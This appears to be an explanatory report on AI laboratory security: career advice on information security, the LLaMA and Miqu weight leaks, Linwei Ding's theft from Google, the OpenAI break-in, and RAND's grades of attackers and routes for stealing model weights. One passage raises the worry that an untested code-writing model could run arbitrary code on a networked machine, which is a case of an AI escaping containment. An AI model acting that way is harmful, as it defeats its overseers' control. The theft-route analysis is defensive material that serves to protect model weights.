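In May 2022 Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim published a follow-up to Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post, which had argued that states would want to steal advanced AI. Ladish and Heim explained why such theft would be so hard to stop. An attacker may need to find only one weak component among the many that an AI project relies on. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 named authors, and each developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the model. The work also depends on rented cloud servers and on outside software such as Linux, whose kernel alone has more than 20 million lines of code.

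They also said spies might target the companies that supply laboratories with chips and software, or AI governance researchers who seem to know something strategic. They thought states' beliefs about AI mattered more than its actual capabilities, because a government that thinks a technology is decisive will try to steal it even if that belief is wrong. Laboratories therefore couldn't be sure how long they had before serious attackers took an interest, and "security is not a feature that's easy to tack on later".

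Some of the attacks they cited did not require a state's backing. Teenagers had probably carried out the 2020 hijacking of famous people's Twitter accounts, and there were early signs that teenagers were also behind a recent theft from the chip designer Nvidia. Ladish and Heim thought that better ordinary practice would have prevented such attacks or made them much more expensive. They left advice on training for a later post but mentioned that Anthropic was hiring.

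One commenter doubted that any laboratory could stop the best-resourced states from taking at least its source code, because those states could exploit so many insiders and suppliers, and expected that only treaties or deterrence would work. One of the two writers called this an open question and thought it worth testing, because many plans for making AI safe fail if nobody can secure its development. The commenter also pointed out that spying can occasionally help, because a developer who learns that its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners. Another commenter asked which secrets were worth keeping when outsiders had already built good open versions of GPT-3. The writer accepted that laboratories still published much of their research, but saw them slowly becoming more cautious. The 2022 case was weakest on this point because it was about future models, and a reader who thought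 those were decades away could reasonably put it aside.

Anthropic's second contribution came from Nova DasSarma, its lead systems architect, who was responsible for security and for getting as much useful computation as possible out of the company's machines. Wiblin interviewed her in March 2022 for an 80,000 Hours podcast episode released that June.

Besides theft, she worried about what a model might do from inside the company. Engineers test a code-writing model by running the programs it produces, and she thought the industry's standard environment for running them isolated them poorly. A new model could end up running arbitrary code on a machine with network access. Security staff would therefore have to contain untested models as well as prevent theft.

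Wiblin suggested that nobody could reliably stop a determined, well-funded attacker from stealing data, and DasSarma said that was "kind of right". She described an attack in which hackers built a working computer out of the logic of an image-compression format and used it to take over iPhones without their owners touching anything. But she thought the most effective attacks were social, such as befriending an employee at a party, getting into the building and plugging in a USB drive. She recommended limiting who can reach the model weights and watching for odd behaviour, such as a login from Nebraska when all the staff are in San Francisco.

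Wiblin then asked whether companies should avoid training models whose leak would be disastrous. DasSarma, whose employer was building increasingly capable models, agreed that the difficulty of securing such models was a reason not to train them. But she expected people to build them anyway, so she wanted tools that would detect attacks in progress.

### From career review to priority path

80,000 Hours published a full review of information security careers on 18 December 2022 and posted it on the EA Forum the following month. Jarrah Bloomfield wrote the review, with contributions from Ladish. Bloomfield described security as a support function in which the good a person does depends mostly on whom they protect. He warned that many organizations have security staff mainly to satisfy regulators and customers, and that people in those jobs often realize they are barely making the organization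 safer.

His training advice was much more detailed than anything before it. He said a degree in computing helps, especially with entry-level jobs, but people can also start in IT support and move into security. He recommended defensive jobs over ethical hacking, because defenders learn about more of an organization's problems. He advised beginners to spend their first few years at a technology company, a bank or a specialist security firm, because a small organization with an important mission may have nobody to teach them. They could move to one after they had built their skills.

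*Information security become a hacker not a consultant* disagreed about the specialist firms and recommended studying alone instead. It described a consulting job that had mostly taught the writer to get through administrative work faster. That is one person's experience, but some consultancies would also fail Bloomfield's own test of whether a beginner can learn from experienced people doing security well.

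In the comments on Bloomfield's review, a reader asked why an organization couldn't just hire ordinary professionals and explain its unusual worries to them. Someone replied by describing a conversation with the head of security at a large technology company about what might happen if AI laboratories leaked powerful models. The head of security recommended, among other things, that the laboratories buy cyber insurance, which would protect their own finances but do nothing for anyone else. The anecdote gave an example, which the 2019 post had lacked, of why a recruit who understood the wider danger might do the job better. The reader was only partly persuaded, arguing that if experts were missing the point, a few good advisers could explain it to them, and relatively few people would need to retrain.

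In February 2023 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published *Jobs that can help with the most important century* on his blog, Cold Takes. He found it plausible that security was as important as alignment research, in terms of how much one more good person would help. This was a stronger claim than earlier career advice on the subject had made. He disagreed that laboratories could solve their main security problems just by hiring from the existing security industry. He argued that AI, being software, is much harder to guard than uranium, yet a state might spend enormous sums to steal it, and the theft could lead to a global catastrophe. He thought few security professionals had faced that combination, and he wanted people to start experimenting with defences early.

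He also thought security was an easier path than alignment, because beginners can learn from a large community of security professionals who don't work on AI. He expected newcomers to start in junior jobs, probably outside AI, and advised against rushing into an AI job that was a bad fit.

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* made the recommendation official. Most of its argument was familiar, but it added newer evidence about jobs. People at key organizations, particularly AI laboratories, often told 80,000 Hours staff that security roles were very important but difficult to fill. The post also cited an official projection that US employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031, or about 3% a year. It repeated the 2019 post's assurance that the skills would pay even without a high-impact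 job.

The laboratories' testimony is the strongest evidence of a shortage. Employers gain from a larger pool of applicants, so they have some reason to exaggerate, but they also know whether their vacancies are filled. The national projection is very weak evidence of a shortage at AI laboratories, since the supply of analysts may grow just as fast as demand. Good career prospects elsewhere are reassuring to people who retrain, but someone who ends up securing a supermarket's payment system does not help with the problem that led 80,000 Hours to recommend the career.

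### Why it took nearly four years

In 2020, 80,000 Hours said it had left information security off its priority list because "we haven't spent much time investigating how people working in the area can best ...". It did not say that it doubted the argument for the career. It lacked a proper review, and it listed the career about four months after one came out.

This explains what happened better than when it happened, because 80,000 Hours could have done the review sooner. The demand that Zabel and Muehlhauser had estimated in 2019, before Anthropic existed, was small for a career that an organization recommends to a large audience. By 2023 several laboratories were hiring and complaining that it was hard, so there were employers to interview and jobs to send people to. 80,000 Hours did not link the timing to this growth in demand, but the reasons it gave in April 2023 are consistent with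 that link.

Another explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made many people take AI more seriously. The release may have sped up the final decision, but it is unlikely to have caused the review, which came out less than three weeks later, or the DasSarma interview, which came eight months before ChatGPT.

These publications were also not independent judgments. Muehlhauser commented on a draft of the 2022 post, Ladish had commented on the 2019 draft and then helped with the career review, and Karnofsky referred readers to that review and to the post by his two colleagues. A small group of acquaintances was refining one argument, so their agreement counts for less than the new information they got from employers.

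### Courses, fellowships and start-ups

Most of the early help was advice and introductions. 80,000 Hours offered one-to-one conversations and a job board. In April 2023, the Google team leader who had retrained software engineers in security started a book club with the opening reading from that training programme. The club was to hold eleven one-hour meetings over 22 weeks, with one to two hours of reading before each. The organizer wanted people with about three years of engineering experience and said recent graduates would find all of the material too difficult. Commenters later asked how the first round had gone, but nobody answered in the thread.

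Later programmes were aimed at security professionals rather than the engineers whom the book club had taught about security. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, which took applications until 27 December 2025, teaches experienced cybersecurity professionals about AI through four months of remote work in small teams with AI security researchers.

80,000 Hours kept promoting the subject, for instance by collecting its podcast guests' opinions in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). In 2026 it rewrote the career review as *AI security* and adopted the same view of who should apply. It now considers the work a much better fit for people who already have security experience, because learning enough about AI is easier than learning security quickly. It advises them to start applying for jobs right away, and suggests that beginners quickly master one narrow subject or join a research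 fellowship such as MATS, Astra or SPAR. It also points founders to new sources of support, including an incubator run by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

This is nearly the reverse of the 2019 hope that people already worried about catastrophe would spend years learning security. The 2026 reasoning is that if powerful systems are a few years away, a career plan that takes five years to produce results is a poor choice. The same plan might have been a good one for somebody who began in 2019.

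### Too many specialists, too few engineers

The growing enthusiasm for security careers worried one mentor, who had advised effective altruists on cybersecurity and other IT careers for a few years, mostly at conferences. The mentor had often reassured people in these fields that they didn't need to retrain as machine-learning researchers. Now people were asking how to retrain as security specialists, and the mentor warned that too many specialists would be bad even for security.

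The mentor argued that skilled engineers who understand the fundamentals can build systems that are robust from the start, often better than a security specialist could. A company with an IT team and one security specialist is probably safer than one with a security team and no other technical staff, because the second company would have nobody to build or repair the systems it was protecting. Organizations working on AI risk also needed infrastructure engineers to run the cloud systems on which they tested models. The mentor still called cybersecurity a great choice, but said good engineers did not have to switch to it.

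Nobody replied on the forum. The mentor gave no figures for either group, so the warning doesn't establish that there were, or soon would be, too many specialists. The point about the mix of skills has better support. DasSarma said that large AI experiments were often simple ideas that needed enormous engineering effort, and that much of the talent for such work was outside AI safety. In *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, Schneier quoted the security writer Ben Rothke, who argued that the wider industry had plenty of generalists, middle managers and advisers but was short of engineers and computer scientists. The most acute shortages 80,000 Hours listed in 2026 were in infrastructure security, verification (checking that developers do what they have agreed to) and hardware.

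Commenters on Bloomfield's review had identified a different gap. One thought organizations most needed heads of security who could explain risks to the chief executive, choose sensible policies and hire well. Another agreed but noted that such people are usually senior, while effective altruists tend to be young. Advice to students could therefore do little to fill these roles for a decade.

### Who followed the advice

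Ladish is the best-documented example of the kind of career move that the 2019 post recommended. He had been a security engineer at a software company, led security for a cryptocurrency company, run his own consultancy, and spent a couple of years studying nuclear and biological risks. He then helped build Anthropic's information security team. By the time he appeared on the podcast episode *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024), he had left to direct Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do as attackers.

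His case is a poor test of the advice, though, because he already had the skills and the interest. DasSarma, too, had already run computer systems for university research groups and worked as a data engineer before joining Anthropic. The reader who applied for a rotation at Google after the 2019 post never reported whether it led to work on AI.

The April 2023 announcement doesn't count the people who had moved into the field because of earlier advice, and Chaver's later estimate of contributors doesn't separate them by how they entered it. A count of readers who became security engineers would overstate the effect. If a laboratory hired ten engineers, and three had read the advice but two of those three would have applied anyway for the pay, the advice would account for one hire. Measuring the effect would require asking recruits why they came, and most of the people a laboratory hires through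 ordinary job advertisements may never have heard of 80,000 Hours.

Ladish's later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, is indirect evidence that the pool of experts grew, though it doesn't show why. In it, he thanked people at several companies and at RAND and Pattern Labs for their work on the problem, and said that some of them had much more experience defending AI companies than he did.

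## Break-ins, leaks and insider theft, 2023 to 2024

Before 2023, people arguing for security careers could not cite a theft from an AI laboratory. Between March 2023 and July 2024, the public learned of four cases in which an AI company lost control of private material. Meta and the French company Mistral each gave model weights to outsiders, who let them leak. A Google engineer copied confidential documents for about a year, and a hacker read OpenAI staff discussions about the company's technology.

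### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. The largest had 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. Meta gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, so that they could study the models on their own machines. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous discussion site. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no single server for Meta to shut down. CyberScoop reported that someone filed a request on Meta's GitHub page, where the company shares code, asking it to add the link.

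Meta's model was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Nobody needed to break into Meta, because the company had sent the weights to outside researchers. It depended on every one of them to keep the file private, and it could neither watch nor dismiss them. Nevo's calculation about 50 trusted employees is much more discouraging when applied to such a group.

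Jeffrey Ladish, who had written the 2022 post on security with Lennart Heim, criticized Meta for distributing the models at all. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted him predicting "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak and asked how the company had assessed the risks before the release. They, too, were mainly concerned with how Meta had distributed the model. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The company evidently didn't consider losing control of such weights a disaster, so the leak is a better example of how permanent leaks are than of the harm that stolen weights can do.

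Mistral had a similar leak in late January 2024, when an anonymous user put a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral offered only as a paid service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He called the employee over-enthusiastic and said Mistral had distributed the model quite openly. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company recognize its own file.

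### A year of copying at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs its AI models, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (March 2024) alleges that from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. This allegedly got them past Google's data loss prevention systems, which are meant to detect confidential material leaving the company.

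The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not allege that he took model weights. The stolen material was closer to algorithmic insights. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

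About three weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and in November he presented it to investors in Beijing. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and said that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance so that Ding would seem to be at work while he was in China. Prosecutors said Google learned of the Beijing presentation and only then, at the end of December, found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

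Agents arrested Ding on 6 March 2024, and the court unsealed the charges the same day. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

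On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Prosecutors had shown the jury his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads the judge was considering.

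On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release for the trade-secret thefts. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Prosecutors wanted 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

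The American government still treats the case as a matter of national security. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related companies and the start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

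It is doubtful that any rival gained from the theft. Ding's lawyers said he had copied the documents as personal notes. One of them told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. The jury still found that he had stolen the secrets, and the judge agreed.

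The case is more useful as evidence about Google's defences than about Chinese spying. In his August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, though at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. One employee with a laptop took thousands of pages from a company that Schneier had thought was probably secure against most state attacks. The engineer also pitched a start-up in Beijing while still employed by Google. An insider working with a competent intelligence service would presumably have avoided that and done better.

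### The break-in that OpenAI kept quiet

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

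The New York Times first reported the break-in on 4 July 2024, almost 15 months after the staff meeting, citing two anonymous sources. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The sources said the executives had kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so did not see a threat to national security.

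Many companies would have made the same choice, since American laws on reporting data breaches mostly concern personal information. Under those laws, a company could lose its most valuable research and not have to report it. The executives' judgment about the hacker is hard to check because OpenAI never asked the FBI, which might have known more about who it was. If the executives were right, someone without a state's resources had got into the place where researchers discussed unreleased work.

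Nobody has published what the messages contained, so outsiders can't tell how much the theft mattered. The forum may have held important algorithmic insights, or only half-finished ideas that would mean little to a reader without the code. The hacker didn't reach the models, perhaps because OpenAI guarded them better than its conversations or because the hacker made little effort to reach them.

By the time the story came out, OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. The Times did not link either step to the break-in, and both came more than a year after it. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. The Times also asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, what would happen if someone stole her company's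 latest technology. She said it probably would not be hugely harmful to society but might help a bad actor "down the road", though she called this speculative. Even Anthropic, which took theft seriously, seems to have been worried mainly about later models in mid-2024.

### Two accounts of a dismissal

The break-in also started a dispute inside OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

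In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said the memo had annoyed OpenAI's leaders and that the personnel department had formally warned him for sharing it with the board. About a year later the company accused him of leaking. By his account, the leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive, which he said was normal practice at the company. He also said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

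An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, disputed this account. She told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said it disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

Neither side has published documents that would settle the question. Aschenbrenner had an interest in presenting himself as punished for a warning, and OpenAI had an interest in denying it. Sharing an internal document with outsiders can be a firing offence even if the person had also complained about security, so the leak could have been a real reason without being the only one. Employees are among the few people who can see how well a laboratory protects itself. If they believe that raising security concerns will get them fired, fewer will do so, whatever OpenAI intended.

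The reason for his dismissal doesn't affect whether the memo was correct. The break-in gives the memo some support, because it showed that an outsider could reach sensitive discussions. But the memo was about states, and the hacker was probably not working for one, if OpenAI was right.

### "Lock Down the Labs"

In June 2024, a month before the Times article, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI might match human researchers by about 2027. One chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", brought his argument about security to a much larger audience than his memo had reached. He wrote that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their secrets to China.

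The chapter distinguishes between protecting weights and protecting what he called algorithmic secrets. He thought stolen weights would matter most once a model could do AI research itself, because a thief could then run many copies and catch up quickly. He thought algorithmic secrets mattered immediately, since laboratories were then working out how to build such a model. He expected the most important of these secrets to leak within one or two years unless the laboratories changed course. RAND's report, published at the end of May, had focused instead on securing model weights.

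He proposed measures much stricter than ordinary corporate security. He wanted data centres disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material and undergo thorough vetting, and several people would have to approve sensitive actions. He doubted that a private company could reach this standard without help from the government, including the National Security Agency. Because such measures take years to build and test, he wanted laboratories to start immediately.

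In the podcast interview, Aschenbrenner cited Ding's case, which had become public three months earlier. He pointed out that Google probably had the best security of any AI laboratory and that Ding had got past it by pasting code into a notes application. The case is fairly strong evidence that laboratories could not yet stop a state, since a state can do anything Ding did, but it doesn't show that a state had already succeeded.

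The case for acting at once depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's timetable. If AI that could replace researchers was three years away, a laboratory that waited would have no time to build defences. If it was twenty years away, much of the know-how worth stealing in 2024 would be obsolete before it became dangerous, and secrecy would slow research in the meantime. He was also starting an investment firm based on his forecasts, so both his money and his reputation depended on them, though he had raised the security problem before then.

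Stricter vetting that excluded people like Ding, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States, would raise legal and practical problems. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality. The Times reported that by some measures almost half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and that policy researchers thought barring foreign talent could seriously slow American AI. Knight said OpenAI needed "the best and brightest minds" and would have to work out how to manage the risks. Aschenbrenner's proposed limits on what each person can access would restrict insiders of any nationality, but would also make it harder for researchers to learn from colleagues on other projects.

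### Thefts that nobody announces

None of the four incidents is publicly known to be a state's theft of a frontier model, but this is only weak evidence that no such theft took place, given how each case became public. The leakers of LLaMA and Miqu posted the weights for anyone to download. Ding advertised his connection with Google to investors. OpenAI's break-in stayed secret until two people talked to a newspaper. An intelligence service that had copied a model would have no reason to post or advertise it.

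The less likely a theft is to become public, the less reassuring it is that none is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2022 saw a 30% chance of a state stealing a leading laboratory's weights by the end of 2024. If the public would hear about only one such theft in ten by then, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 28%. If the public would hear about nine in ten, it should fall to about 4%. The Google and OpenAI cases took a long time to come to light, even though one involved a careless thief and the other was discussed at a large staff meeting. These delays suggest that the lower rate is closer to the truth for a skilled spy.

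The incidents therefore showed more about how material could get out than about who was taking it. Ding's method suggests monitoring what employees copy between applications as well as which files they send. The OpenAI case suggests treating research discussions as secrets in their own right. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks suggest that a company should send outsiders only weights that it would accept being published.

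## RAND's report on securing model weights

The leaks and thefts of 2023 and 2024 revealed only a few of the ways to get material out of an AI company. On 30 May 2024 RAND published a much fuller account, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorts attackers into five grades, estimates how likely each grade is to succeed, and describes five matching levels of protection. Writers on laboratory security have since used these scales to describe how much protection a model has or needs.

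### The authors and their evidence

Sella Nevo, the lead author, directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. Four of the other five authors also worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, was co-founder and chief executive of Pattern Labs, a security start-up that could gain business if laboratories took theft more seriously.

RAND had released an interim version of the report in 2023. Nevo discussed it late that year in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. He wasn't worried about the models that existed then, but thought it plausible that models would matter a great deal to national security within two years. He thought the industry was not on track to protect them from the attackers who would want them in a few years.

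Laboratories had their own security plans and good reasons to keep the details private. But if a theft would harm the public, people outside the company have a stake in whether its security team has judged the danger correctly, and officials had no common terms for asking about this. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in which they promised stronger protection for more dangerous models, but Nevo and colleagues found that such policies still lacked concrete plans for security measures. The researchers wanted to show which attackers a company's security measures would stop.

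The US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used general guide, lets each organization set its own requirements. Nevo and colleagues thought this reasonable for a company that risks only its own money, but for AI laboratories they preferred fixed security levels with specific measures. They also warned that a fixed list can distract a security team from the weaknesses of its own systems, and said they did not intend theirs as a compliance standard.

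The report's main evidence came from interviews with 32 experts. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six held other senior jobs there. Another six did information security work for governments on national security, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier organizations and two specialists in insider threats. The report also draws on academic papers, company reports and news coverage of past attacks.

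Unlike earlier writers, Nevo and colleagues could ask people who ran the defences and others who knew how states attack. But they combined the answers and did not publish an assessment of any particular company.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

Fifteen of the 38 routes, which the authors call attack vectors, are ordinary computer attacks. An attacker might exploit outdated software, take over an employee's account, break the system that controls access, or bypass it by finding a less secure copy of the weights. Five more routes are specific to AI, including flaws in machine-learning software and attempts to reproduce a model from its answers. Three run through suppliers, and three more involve reaching isolated networks or listening in from outside.

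Seven routes depend on physical access, ranging from planting a small device to a military takeover. The remaining five work through people and organizations, for instance by bribing or blackmailing staff or getting a spy hired.

Nevo and colleagues kept an attack route on the list if they found that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to unpublished attacks that used it. Readers can check the public cases, but for the unpublished attacks they have to rely on the experts' testimony.

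Many of the publicly known attacks were not especially sophisticated. RAND (2024) described a break-in at LastPass, a password manager company, that began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. But RAND also assumed that states had methods nobody else knew about. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks had never become public.

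### Five grades of attacker

RAND's report graded attackers by operational capacity (OC), which depends mainly on how many skilled people work on an operation, for how long, and with how much money.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
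| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gang, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored group on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation |

The resources an attacker devotes to a target matter more than the attacker's label, so a capable hacker group that gives a target little attention counts as OC2.

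Insiders are hard to place on the scale because their advantage is access rather than money or skill. Nevo and colleagues put them in OC3 with criminal gangs because defending robustly against either group takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The difference between OC4 and OC5 is largely how much a government wants something. The report estimates that the leading states could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. At the full budget of $10 million each, 100 OC4 operations would cost $1 billion, as much as the largest single OC5 operation. A laboratory therefore has to judge how high a priority it is for a foreign government, as well as whether it is a target at all.

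The authors also warned that estimates based on the full cost of an attack understate what states can do. Developing a way to break into a popular web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that has already developed one can reuse it at little extra cost.

### Who would succeed at what

Nevo and colleagues then estimated how likely each grade of attacker would be to succeed by each route. Their table has 190 scores from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each step covering 20 percentage points. The rows below are a sample, with the scores converted to percentages.

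| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software that the company hasn't updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | Under 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting staff | Under 20% | Under 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
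| Military takeover | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20–40% |

Each figure is the chance that one attacker succeeds in one operation against an average technology company with basic protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, though reaching them may still take several more steps.

The second row covers machine-learning software, including the programs engineers use to train and run models. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that it was "shockingly insecure" even by the standards of other software, because the industry was rushing to market and the programs relied on a lot of outside code. An amateur still had less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in it, while a top-priority state operation had more than an 80% chance. A criminal gang scored as high as a standard state operation, so a laboratory would need to fix these flaws even if no government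 were interested in it. By contrast, only states had more than a 20% chance of getting a spy hired.

The chance that at least one of many attackers gets in is higher than the chance that a particular attacker does. For example, with invented numbers, if 50 amateurs try independently and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

The strongest states had more than an 80% chance of succeeding on 20 of the 38 routes. Amateurs had more than a 20% chance on ten, and did best against out-of-date software, careless employees and exposed passwords. On nine routes, only states score above 1. The report's main text mentions eight such routes and its summary mentions "about a dozen", which shows that the scores are rough.

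### Why partial defence fails

Strong security against one route of attack doesn't make up for weak security against another. Good encryption doesn't help if an employee with permission to read the weights takes a bribe.

Suppose a thief has five independent routes to the weights, each with a 20% chance of working. The thief fails only if all five routes fail, which has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of theft is about 67%. Closing one route completely lowers that chance only to about 59%, while halving the chance of success on every route lowers it to about 41%.

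These numbers would be too pessimistic for a theft that needs several steps in a row, since three steps with a 60% chance each would all succeed only about 22% of the time. Real routes also aren't independent, because an attacker skilled at one may be good at the others, and an alert security team may notice several attempts. The illustration still shows why a company that fixes its most obvious weakness may be only slightly safer.

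The method Nevo and colleagues used to build their levels of protection also has a limit. As a rule, they required defence against a route only at levels meant for attackers who scored above 1 on it. An attacker with a 15% chance of succeeding by a route would score 1, so the rule wouldn't require defence against that route. Five independent routes at 15% each would give that attacker about a 56% chance overall. Nevo and colleagues adjusted the levels after consulting experts, so the final lists don't follow mechanically from the scores, but a company that meets a level's requirements could still face many small risks at once.

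Defenders can use the same multiplication by making a thief get through several layers of security. If each layer fails 20% of the time and the failures are independent, two layers both fail 4% of the time and four all fail 0.16% of the time. The report recommends two independent layers at the third level of protection, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. Layers are hard to keep independent in practice, since a single administrator may be able to switch off several.

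### Five levels of protection

Each security level, or SL, is meant to stop the attacker grade of the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has everything listed for SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password; limits on who can open sensitive files; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Lone professionals and low-priority attacks by capable groups | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a log of every sensitive action; outside security reviews |
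| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; confidential computing; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | A completely isolated network for the weights; supervision of everyone who goes near them |

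Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. The technology was not yet ready for everyday use with AI models in mid-2024.

A company can reach SL1 largely by buying standard products and using them properly. SL2 requires it to apply good practice everywhere, but does not cover insider threats, which the report calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3 the company tries to minimize the places where it can be attacked. At SL4 it stops trusting software and ordinary hardware at the most critical points, and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

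RAND's report defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the corresponding attackers, or most of them, but it defines SL5, the level for the strongest attackers, more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The scale makes it easier to compare the incidents of 2023 and 2024. Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's documents, was an insider, so stopping him would have required SL3. If OpenAI was right that its hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government, SL2 might have been enough, although the levels are for protecting weights and the hacker took details from staff discussions. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, which conflicts with the first SL1 measure, keeping sensitive data inside the organization. But Meta didn't treat LLaMA as a model it had to protect, and Nevo and colleagues exclude such models from their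 recommendations.

### What could be done within a year, and what could not

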